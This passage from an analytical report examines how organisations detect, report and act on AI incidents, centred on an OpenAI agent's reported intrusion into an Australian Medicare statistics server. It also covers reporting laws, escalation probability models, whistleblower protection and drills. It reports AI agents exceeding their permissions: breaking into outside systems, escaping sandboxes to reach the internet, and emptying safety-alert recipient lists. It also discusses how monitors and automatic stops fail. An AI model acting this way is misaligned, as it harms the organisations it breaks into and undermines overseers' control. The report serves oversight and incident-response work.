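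Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Mediafax, citing Politico, OpenAI's fuller account was that the model had retrieved credentials after all. OpenAI had spent at least 29 days establishing the facts before it wrote to the agency, and one of its main reassurances was still wrong. The minister's staff could not have caught the error, because only OpenAI had the record of what its model had done.

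The two sides also had no common way to rate severity. Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low", and its head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, planned to mention it to the minister's advisers at a regular catch-up. The minister responded by asking for an urgent formal meeting. Within a week, the prime minister had told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern".

Both reactions were reasonable. The agency rated the damage to its data, which was slight. Ministers were alarmed that an AI agent had broken into a government website, apparently for the first time anywhere, which a scale for damaged data doesn't measure. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, did not contradict himself when he called the incident "utterly unacceptable" and its impact "relatively minor".

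The rating also affected who was told about the breach. On 19 September, someone in the minister's office texted McDonald to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies such behaviour. He had not, because his team had been treating the breach as a cyber incident, much as OpenAI's responders had in July. The office suggested contacting the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

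Two organisations are unlikely to have agreed on a severity scale before an incident, especially if they have never dealt with each other. The sender can instead report the facts needed to rate severity on any scale, such as what the agent accessed, whether it still had access, and whether anyone had told it to do this. The recipient can then apply its own scale and see that the incident concerns AI safety as well as security.

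### Finding the right person to tell

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to how OpenAI had notified the government. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public can report security flaws, and he called this unacceptable.

The address was the right one by the conventions of security research. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Staff validate each finding, a security engineer reviews the report, and OpenAI then generally sends it through whatever channel the recipient has set up. The company does not commit to strict publication deadlines. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's staff followed this policy in the Medicare case, but their email reads as if they did.

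The policy suits a researcher who has found a vulnerability but has not used it to enter the system. Usually nobody has been harmed yet, and a careless report wastes the recipient's time. But OpenAI's model had entered the system, and Services Australia needed to find out what the model had accessed. The message should therefore have gone to the people who handle intrusions rather than to a mailbox for vulnerability reports.

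Gallagher has conceded that the agency could manage the mailbox better and that the mailbox attracts hoaxes. An email announcing that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare website might well look like another hoax. A national cyber agency can help confirm that such a message is genuine because it may know both organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which has this role in Australia, contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the day after it learned of the breach. OpenAI's disclosure policy allows the company to share reports with such agencies. If OpenAI had copied the ASD into its email, someone could have confirmed much sooner that the message was genuine.

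OpenAI could also have telephoned. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that national auditors found the agency had processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Those cases concerned personal information and may have gone through a different team, so they don't explain the unread email, but they suggest that a sender should not assume an email has reached someone who will act on it.

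### What the law requires

Several laws require organisations to report problems with AI systems, but they differ in who must report to whom, and some do not yet apply.

| Law | Who must tell whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | An organisation using a high-risk system tells its supplier and the national regulator | Without undue delay, or immediately after a serious incident | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
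| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The supplier of a high-risk system tells the national regulator | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, the same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
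| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The developer of a frontier model tells the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer tells the state | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 26 comes closest of these to a full rule for a handoff. If the benefits agency were in the EU, its software would probably count as high-risk, because it helps decide who receives public support. Once the agency had reason to think that normal use of the software might endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to inform the supplier and the regulator and suspend the software.

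But the article addresses the agency as a whole and doesn't specify which employee must tell whom. The reviewer's concern could go no further than her team leader, and the agency might never realise it had something to report. The duty to suspend could also make officials reluctant to report. An agency that wanted only to pause rejections of people on four-weekly pay would have to consider whether the law required it to switch off the whole system.

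Article 73 applies once there has been a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The supplier must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the supplier, or in some cases the user, becomes aware of the incident.

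The 15-day limit applies only to serious incidents, and an event counts as one only if the AI system led to it, directly or indirectly. A supplier that blames the user can therefore argue that it is not aware of any serious incident and that the 15 days have not begun. The Post Office blamed postmasters for Horizon's shortfalls for years, and a rule like this would have done little to make it report them. Article 73 is stricter about deaths, which the supplier must report as soon as it suspects a link. The article also lets suppliers send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which removes one excuse for waiting.

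Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that does. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives a company five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

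The five-day limit probably did not apply to the Medicare breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of that intrusion. The Medicare model was also internal, and the website it broke into was outside the EU. If the limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

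California's law applies whether or not a model has been released, but it covers fewer kinds of incident, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at a statistics website that injured nobody probably falls outside all of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and EU rules, covers models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

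Some behaviour fits none of the categories even when the right law applies. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Reuters reported, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI replied that it had seen the episode as misalignment rather than a security incident. The wiki's owner might have wanted to be told in either case. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines an incident more broadly, as an event that caused or could have caused harm. Under that definition, a developer could not avoid reporting a break-in just because the agent had found nothing valuable.

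None of the five rules requires a developer to tell an organisation that its model has affected it. Four require reports only to public authorities, and the fifth, Article 26, also requires users to inform their suppliers. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff determine after an incident whether the company has a legal duty to report it and whether any other outreach is "advisable". Whether OpenAI told Services Australia, which was not its customer, depended on the second judgment.

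A report to an authority can also wait unread. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the regulator seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, but doesn't require it to have anyone on duty. A supplier could meet the two-day deadline for reporting a power grid failure by sending an email on Friday evening, and the regulator might not open it until Monday.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome this. Anthropic said that even without a requirement, it would notify the Australian authorities of such an incident "within a matter of days, or sooner".

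### OpenAI's tracks for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected behaviour, none of which concerned the Medicare breach.

Once an OpenAI employee has flagged a case, safety and alignment staff investigate what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then place the case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a slower track with no fixed timetable.

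Cases that affect third parties typically belong on the slower track. OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible" in such cases. It gives no number of days for this notice, even when a model has broken into somebody else's website, although it does set a publication deadline for cases where a model misleads its developer in a test.

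There are good reasons to delay publishing such a case. Describing the flaw in the Medicare site while it was still online would have told other attackers where to look. The affected organisation may also want time before the news comes out. On 18 September, McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. By then the site had been offline for three days, so he was no longer protecting it from attackers, but his team was still checking its logs and the minister had not yet received her full briefing.

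These are reasons to delay publication, but they don't justify keeping the news from the affected organisation, which can fix the flaw only if it knows about it. The framework sets deadlines for telling the public but says only that the slower track may include notifying third parties. It needs a separate, much shorter deadline for private notice, which could run from the moment OpenAI has good reason to think one of its models has entered someone else's system.

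Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. That is the best argument for delaying private notice as well. OpenAI was searching through billions of agent runs, and it has now notified more than 100 organisations. If it had written to each of them at the first suspicion, some would have spent days looking for a break-in that never happened. Recipients would also learn to ignore such messages after too many false alarms.

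The Medicare case gives a rough idea of how much staff time a false alarm would have taken. Services Australia's security staff took about two working days to validate a true report. A false one might have taken somewhat longer, since it is hard to prove that nothing happened. By comparison, the agency's website remained open to attack for at least another 29 days while OpenAI checked. The agency also had server logs that OpenAI could not see, so the two could have established the facts faster by working together. Some organisations delete such logs after a few weeks, so a late notice can leave them unable to check what happened.

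Legal caution can also lengthen the wait, though there is no evidence that it did so here. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and the government is considering whether the breach was a criminal offence. A company that reports such an incident may be handing over evidence against itself, so its lawyers will want to read the message first, and each reading takes time. A fixed deadline would help because staff could tell the lawyers when the message has to go out.

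Delay can also backfire on the company. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Without a timetable for the slower track, outsiders can't tell whether an unreported case is under investigation or OpenAI has decided to keep it quiet. The company could reduce this doubt by publishing the number of cases on the track and the age of the oldest, without revealing details of any case.

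OpenAI has since changed its position on private notice. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. This is a statement of intent, and nobody outside the company has yet published figures on how quickly it sends the notices.

### What a first notice should contain

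A partial notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it. In mid-August, OpenAI could probably have sent Services Australia something like this:

> "On 18 June, at about 18:30 UTC, one of our AI agents ran commands on your Medicare statistics server through the public reporting page. Nobody told it to do this. We don't yet know everything it read, and we haven't ruled out passwords. Please take the page offline if you can, and keep your server logs from June. We'll write again by Friday even if we have nothing new. You can reach our incident team at any hour on the number below, and we've sent a copy to the ASD so that you can check this message is genuine."

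The message separates what OpenAI knows from what it doesn't. OpenAI did this less clearly in its real email, when it reported finding no evidence of access to credentials. The message also includes two requests that the agency could act on before anyone had finished investigating.

OpenAI should then stay responsible for the concern until a person at the agency accepts it. If nobody had answered by the next working day, OpenAI could have phoned the agency or asked the ASD to find the right person. The agency could forward mailbox messages straight to the operations centre, where somebody was awake at 2.42 in the morning.

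## How losses at separate links combine

The benefits agency in the invented case could make every handoff fairly reliable and still lose almost half of its concerns, because a concern has to get through all of them. The chance that a detected concern changes the process is

> passed on × understood × in time × acted on

where each term is the chance of success at that link, given that the earlier links succeeded. With invented values of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, the result is 0.55.

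The condition matters when an agency takes the values from its own records. Staff may hurry when they understand that somebody will miss the rent, so concerns they understand may arrive in time more often than reports in general. Using the on-time rate for all reports would then make the chain look worse than it is.

Improving the weakest link raises the overall success rate the most. If reviewers always passed on their concerns, the rate would rise only to 61 per cent, but if concerns arrived in time 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, it would rise to 62 per cent. For 90 per cent of concerns to succeed, every link would have to work about 97 per cent of the time. That is difficult for people who have other work to do, so organisations often add a second channel instead.

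### What a second channel adds

Suppose the agency's reviewers also report each concern to an audit team, which takes it to a different official who can suspend the software. If this channel has the same values and fails independently of the other one, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

> 1 − (1 − 0.55)² = 0.80

Now suppose both channels end with the same official. A concern has a 0.61 chance of getting through the first three links of either channel, and then it needs her to act:

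> [1 − (1 − 0.61)²] × 0.90 = 0.76

Further channels to this official would help less and less, and no number of them could raise the result above 0.90.

A bill Anthropic has drafted for the US Congress would create a last link of this kind. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the department could act to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. This would protect developers from hasty or conflicting orders, but no evaluator's report could lead to a halt unless the department was willing to go to court. The bill is an early draft and may change.

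### Why backups fail together

Channels often share an unplanned link. The audit team's mailbox may forward to the inbox that the team leader uses, or both officials may answer to a manager who dislikes suspensions. The two helpdesks that postmasters could call about Horizon worked as one longer chain, because Fujitsu's helpdesk waited for the Post Office's to investigate first.

Two channels can also fail together because the people in them think alike. Suppose each channel succeeds with 85 per cent of familiar faults but only 25 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and concerns are split evenly between the two kinds. Each channel still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 71 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they failed independently. For unfamiliar faults it is only 44 per cent. OpenAI's responders in July treated the agents' behaviour as a security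 problem. A second team of security engineers might well have done the same, so someone who studies model behaviour would have been a better backup.

Shared errors are a particular problem when the second reviewer is another AI system. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions, all of which had known correct verdicts. They then measured the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent. When they asked the same model again, the typical correlation was close to 1, and a majority vote of three answers was hardly better than a single answer. Between freely downloadable models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

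In a simplified version of the study's model, if each AI reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between reviewers is 0.6, a majority vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer. The study is a preprint. It used benchmark questions, so the correlation could be higher or lower for flagged transcripts of AI agents.

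A backup can also weaken the original channel, because people may assume that somebody else has used the other one. This effect would have to be large to make the backup harmful. In the example with independent channels, two channels would do worse than one only if the chance that a concern is passed on fell from 0.90 to below about 0.54 in both.

### What extra approval steps do

A second channel also lets through more false concerns. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations that sometimes reject good projects or accept bad ones. It compares a *hierarchy*, where a project needs everyone's approval, with a *polyarchy*, where one person's approval is enough.

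The same comparison works for concerns. Suppose a screener passes on 90 per cent of true concerns and 20 per cent of false ones. If two independent screeners must both pass a concern, 81 per cent of the true ones and 4 per cent of the false ones get through. If either may pass it, the figures are 99 and 36 per cent. For 1,000 flags, of which 100 are true, this gives:

| Rule | True concerns passed, of 100 | False concerns passed, of 900 |
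|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 90 | 180 |
| Both screeners must pass it | 81 | 36 |
| Either screener may pass it | 99 | 324 |
| Two of three must pass it | 97 | 94 |

Requiring a second approval therefore removes 144 false concerns and loses nine true ones. This is worthwhile if missing a true concern is less than 16 times as bad as handling a false one. If missing one is worse than that, either screener alone should be able to pass a concern on. With a third compulsory approval, only 73 of the true concerns would get through.

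Managers can easily misjudge this trade-off because they see the false concerns that a new approval step removes, but not the true ones it also removes. An approval step added after a run of false alarms will therefore seem to have worked.

Requiring two approvals out of three avoids much of the dilemma. Compared with a single screener, it passes more true concerns and about half as many false ones. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Christensen and Knudsen showed in 2010 that such intermediate structures can achieve combinations of errors that neither pure form can, but require consulting more people. Here the third screener would have to read only the 306 flags on which the other two disagreed.

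All these figures assume that the screeners err independently. If they made exactly the same errors, every rule in the table would give the same result as one screener.

Li and Hai's results suggest that choosing the right rule matters more than modelling shared errors precisely. When they set the number of approvals required according to the loss from each kind of error, treating the models' errors as independent, losses fell by about 13 per cent compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors brought the total reduction to about 16 per cent.

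The effect of an approval step also depends on what people are approving. If two managers must approve a suspension, either can block a justified one, whereas if both must approve a restart, either can keep a faulty process switched off. An agency worried about missed faults should therefore require fewer approvals to stop a process than to restart it.

### A protected channel to a board or regulator

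A channel to a board or regulator can bypass a manager who has reasons not to hear a concern. In the Robodebt case, for example, a lawyer with such a channel could have sent the 2014 advice to someone outside the two departments instead of relying on officials who wanted the scheme. People who use the channel need protection because the manager they bypass often controls their pay and career.

Hospitals in England offer some evidence on second channels, although theirs lead to another clinical team rather than a board. Under Martha's Rule, introduced after the death of a patient, Martha Mills, patients, families and staff can ask a different team for a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 4,336 concerned acute deterioration,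 and 2,504 of those led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

The scheme seems to find patients the usual route misses. Hospitals normally escalate a patient's care when an early warning score, based on signs such as heart rate and temperature, gets too high. From June 2025, hospitals recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 81 per cent of these cases the score would not have triggered escalation. More than two-thirds of those patients had their treatment changed or were transferred. A relative's worry doesn't depend on the measurements behind the score, so the call is a fairly independent backup.

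These are management figures without a comparison group, and the usual route might have caught some of the patients later. NHS England (2026) says the National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a fuller national evaluation.

About two-thirds of the calls did not concern acute deterioration. Many of those still raised a clinical problem or a failure of communication, so they weren't all false alarms. The load was also light, at about five calls per reporting hospital site in March 2026. A board that meets every two months could not handle urgent calls this way. It would need an investigator on duty who can get the records without asking the executives, who would otherwise become a shared link.

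Retaliation is a greater danger for an employee who reports her own company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but not people who report AI risks that are still legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

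California's AI law protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A federal bill would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe that an AI company has failed to respond to a specific danger to the public, even if the company has broken no other law. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

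The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn were in a related position. Koch et al. (2026) write in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Another, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI says that the dismissals were about sensitive information and that it is still committed to outside evaluation.

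An evaluator that gets its information from a company's employees relies on people the company can fire. Direct access to the records would make the evaluator more independent. A written list of what employees may share would also make them safer. The list would make it harder for the company to use confidentiality as a pretext, and for an employee to claim that an improper disclosure was part of the job.

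### Letting the detector stop the process

If the person who notices a fault can stop the process, several links are no longer needed. A benefits reviewer who could hold all rejections of people on four-weekly pay would not need anyone else to understand her email before Friday. The invented chain loses 45 concerns in 100, but with stop authority she would lose only those where she hesitated or failed to carry out the hold.

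Toyota's assembly lines are the best-known example. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before it has moved a set distance. Most pulls therefore need not stop the line for long, if at all. Toyota combines the cord with many other practices, so its reputation for quality doesn't show how much the cord contributes. Also, a car on a production line can usually wait, but a tenant may not be able to. Martha's Rule gives staff less power, since they can demand a review but can't order a change in treatment.

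False stops become more common as more people have this authority. If 50 reviewers could each switch off the benefits software, and each did so wrongly in one week out of a hundred, about two weeks out of five would have at least one needless shutdown. Letting reviewers pause only the affected cases would limit the damage.

Stop authority can also make reviewers less independent. A reviewer with no say over the software can criticise it freely, but one who could have stopped it and didn't will share the blame for any fault, so she has a reason to play it down. A reviewer who does stop it is also easier to retaliate against, because everyone knows who caused the delay. An official could reduce both problems by confirming or lifting each hold within a day and taking responsibility for it from then on. If the official doesn't answer, the hold should stay in place. Otherwise, the official could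 override the reviewer by not responding.

### Automatic stops

With an automatic stop, a failed handoff no longer leaves the process running. If the benefits software held every flagged rejection until a person cleared it, a lost email would leave the rejection on hold. The rejection could still take effect if someone cleared it wrongly, but not because everyone overlooked the concern.

Hospitals have tested this with software for ordering medicines. Many alerts are soft stops, which a doctor can click past. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that a hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist.

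A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007 tested a nearly hard-stop alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to usual practice. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57 per cent of the new alerts succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those in the comparison group.

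The hospitals' review board ended the trial early because the new alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm. The new alert had appeared 194 times, so roughly one in fifty alerts led to a delay that the board considered serious. The trial measured what doctors prescribed, not how many patients the alert saved from bleeding, so it can't show whether the delays were worth it.

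Needless stops increase quickly as flags become less reliable. The monitor in the earlier triage example would stop the process needlessly about ten times for every real problem it caught. Automatic stops therefore suit violations that software can detect with near certainty, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox, and processes that can restart with little disruption.

An automatic stop is also not fully independent of the staff who oversee it. If the monitor that triggers the stop misses a problem, staff who rely on the same monitor will miss it too. Staff may also leave it to the software to stop a run, as may have happened at OpenAI in September when a run failed to stop by itself.

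The rule OpenAI was planning in August, which would end evaluations automatically, would avoid part of this difficulty because it responds to people's silence as well as to the monitor's alert. When an agent emptied the recipient lists for safety alerts, a similar rule for those alerts would have stopped the agent's work.

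## How organisations test whether the links hold

The success rates in the hypothetical chain, which lost 45 of every 100 detected concerns, were guesses. The benefits agency could replace them with figures from its own records, then learn more by planting made-up concerns and checking whether they change anything.

### Tracing concerns forward and harms backward

An auditor at the agency might pick forty of last year's concerns at random and trace each one from the reviewer who found it. Some will have led to a changed process or a refusal with reasons, and others will have reached someone who took no further action. The auditor has to draw the sample from records made at the point of detection, such as the reviewers' own notes and emails, because any concern in the head of housing support's inbox has already got through most of the chain.

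This forward trace misses anything nobody wrote down, and it can miss the most serious concerns because they are rare. If one concern in 200 is about a serious fault, a random sample of forty will contain none of them about 82 per cent of the time. The auditor can also trace every concern someone rated severe, and report those separately.

A backward trace starts with harms, such as rejections that a tribunal overturned, and searches for the earliest warning about each one. It can find warnings that nobody logged, such as a phone call. But it misses harms that nobody complained about. It also misses warnings that were not followed by harm, so it can't show how often staff were right to ignore similar warnings.

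OpenAI traced the incident backward for its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The report's timeline starts on 20 April 2026, when agents first wrote a file of their own to Artifactory. The first staff sighting it reports came around 26 May, about 36 days later. An auditor needs both dates because better handoffs could have helped only after someone had seen something.

Sometimes a backward trace turns up no warning. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses the incidents in which the company's models broke into outside systems during tests. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed anything before then, better escalation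 would not have helped. But the letter relies on Anthropic's answers, and a trace that also covered staff messages might show that someone had noticed something odd.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what an agency needs to know about its links, though each can look better than it should:

| Measure | How to count it | What can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted by a named owner | Concerns that a named person agreed to pursue, out of all concerns raised | Staff click "accept" to clear the screen. |
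| Time at each link | Hours from one party sending a concern to the next party accepting it | The clock starts only when the recipient opens the message. |
| Share closed with reasons | Concerns with a recorded decision and a reason that someone could dispute, out of all concerns raised | Staff paste in a stock phrase such as "no action required". |
| Share of changes verified | Changes that someone tested after they took effect, out of all changes ordered | Staff test only the cases in the original report. |

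An informed refusal to change the process counts as a success for the chain. Otherwise, officials could improve their figures by agreeing to everything.

Staff can verify a change too early. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. According to the company's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that afternoon, so anyone who checked then would have concluded that the repair worked. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. Staff should repeat the check after the process restarts. They should also test for the harm itself, such as whether an agent can reach the internet by any route, not only the one they closed.

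### Concerns missing from the figures

Average closing times usually leave out concerns that never close. Suppose the agency received ten concerns ninety days ago. It closed six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 days, and the other four are still open. The average closing time is five days, but including the open cases at their present age would raise it to 39 days, and it would keep rising until they closed.

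The usual average also makes good work look bad. If the agency closes one of the old cases tomorrow, its average closing time will rise from 5 days to about 17, so a manager who watches that average has a reason to leave old cases open.

A better figure is the share of all concerns that staff closed within a set time. Here it is 50 per cent within a week. The agency should leave out concerns less than a week old, since nobody yet knows whether they will meet the limit. Statisticians can include these newer cases by treating the time each open one has been open as a minimum.

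Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that human reviews "almost always happen within a week" of an agent producing the transcript. This figure covers only the few transcripts that people reviewed, not the flags that never reached a person, and it doesn't measure how long a problem lasted after the review. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Anthropic also report how quickly people resolved the problems.

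Logs also leave out concerns that nobody entered. An agency can estimate how many there are by comparing two sources, a method called *capture–recapture* that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the ticket log holds 40 separate concerns from last year. Interviews with reviewers produce 30, of which 20 are also in the log. The log therefore caught two-thirds of the concerns that reviewers remembered. If it caught two-thirds of all concerns, the total is

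> 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two sources together contain 50 different concerns, so about 10 are in neither. With numbers this small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, so a concern in the log is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. In practice, both sources are likely to pick up an obvious fault and miss an obscure one. Suppose there were really 100 concerns, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. The log caught 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 13 per cent of the obscure ones, while the interviews caught 60 per cent and 10 per cent. On average, this would also put 40 concerns in the log, 30 in the interviews and 20 in both. The agency would again estimate a total of 60 and believe that it was missing 10 concerns, when it was missing 50.

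Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If reviewers don't bother to write a ticket once they have told someone in person, the overlap will be too small. A third source, such as tribunal decisions, would let a statistician estimate some of this dependence. But a reviewer who is afraid to file a ticket may also be afraid to speak in an interview, so the agency should usually treat the result as a minimum.

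### Planted concerns, tabletop exercises and stop tests

Testers can plant a made-up problem to find gaps that the records don't show. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, because the setting that turned off logging also turned off the safeguards. An auditor could have read the log for months without learning that flags were missing. A planted message that should have raised a flag might have exposed the gap in the first week.

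The cheapest live test is a *tabletop exercise*, in which the people in the chain talk through a scenario together. It quickly shows whether two officials each think the other has the authority to suspend the software. But everyone at the table is paying attention and knows there is a problem, so the exercise would not have revealed that Services Australia's staff had left a mailbox unread for a day and a half.

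In an *unannounced drill*, the tester plants a problem without telling most of the staff. This tests whether people notice the problem and pass it on while doing their ordinary work.

A *stop test* checks that an order to stop a process works. At the benefits agency, the official in charge could switch off the live income check for ten minutes one evening, after the payment file has gone to the bank. Staff would confirm that no rejections went out, then switch the check back on. A similar test at OpenAI might have exposed the fault in its automatic stop before the September escape.

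An organisation can test each link separately, which is easier to arrange than an end-to-end test and shows exactly what to repair. But if a tester gives the official a complete, well-written record, the test shows only how she treats such records. In an end-to-end test, she receives what the earlier links passed on, which may have lost part of the original concern.

### Running an end-to-end test safely

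Suppose the agency wants to know what would happen if its software miscounted fortnightly pay. A tester creates nine fictitious claimants with bank details that can't receive money. She adds their wrongly rejected claims, with matching payroll records, to the reviewer's weekly sample. Each claim carries a hidden code that keeps it out of the agency's letters and statistics.

One person, the controller, runs the test and can end it at any time. They end it if a real emergency needs the same staff, or if somebody is about to do something that would affect a real claimant, such as switching off the whole income check. They also set a time limit, so that the test doesn't run for months if the concern gets lost.

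Very few others should know about the test. The engineer who would carry out a hold has to know, so that he applies it only to the made-up claims. If the test includes the software supplier, one person there should know too. The reviewer, the team leader and the head of housing support should not know. The agency should tell all its staff in advance that it runs such tests, without giving dates, or they may feel tricked.

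Once the engineer has applied the hold, the tester submits one more made-up claim to see whether the hold works. She then scores what happened:

| Score | What the tester compares | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What the head of housing support understood, against six facts in the reviewer's report | She knew four of the six. She had not heard about the rent deadline or how uncertain the estimate was. |
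| Time | When the hold took effect, against the deadline | The hold took effect five hours before the deadline. |
| Action | Whether the software holds the extra claim | It rejected the claim, because the hold covered only one district. |

The hold failed this test because the software kept rejecting claims that the hold should have covered. Averaging the three scores would hide this failure. The scores also indicate different repairs, since a better form might supply the missing deadline but would not fix the hold.

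Afterwards, the controller tells everyone who took part that it was a test, ideally on the same day, and goes through what happened with them. Somebody has to delete the made-up claims and check that nobody has treated them as evidence about real ones.

### How many drills are enough

A few drills can expose an unreliable chain. If the agency loses 45 per cent of its concerns, it has about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one in five drills.

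Showing that a chain is good takes far more. Suppose the agency runs thirty drills and loses none of the concerns. If the true loss rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be

> (1 − p)³⁰

If an agency loses a proportion *p* of concerns, the chance that it loses none in thirty drills is (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. After thirty perfect drills, the agency can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that it loses less than about one concern in ten. When no concern is lost, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The agency needs 59 drills without a loss to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 per cent. If it loses one concern in thirty drills, the upper limit rises to about 15 per cent.

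Running thirty drills at one a fortnight takes more than a year, and by then the agency may have changed its software or staff. The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real concerns. Thirty drills about fortnightly pay would show little about how the agency handles a fault that nobody there has seen before.

### What hospital drills have found

The most detailed evidence comes from New York's hospitals, where health officials have used drills to follow a concern through several links. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017), in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases*, report 95 unannounced drills in 49 emergency departments. In each drill, an actor posed as a patient with a fever and either a measles rash, which was painted on, or a cough and a recent trip to the Middle East, which suggested the respiratory disease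 MERS. An evaluator came in separately and recorded the times. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill. If the actor waited more than half an hour without an initial assessment, the drill ended and the hospital failed.

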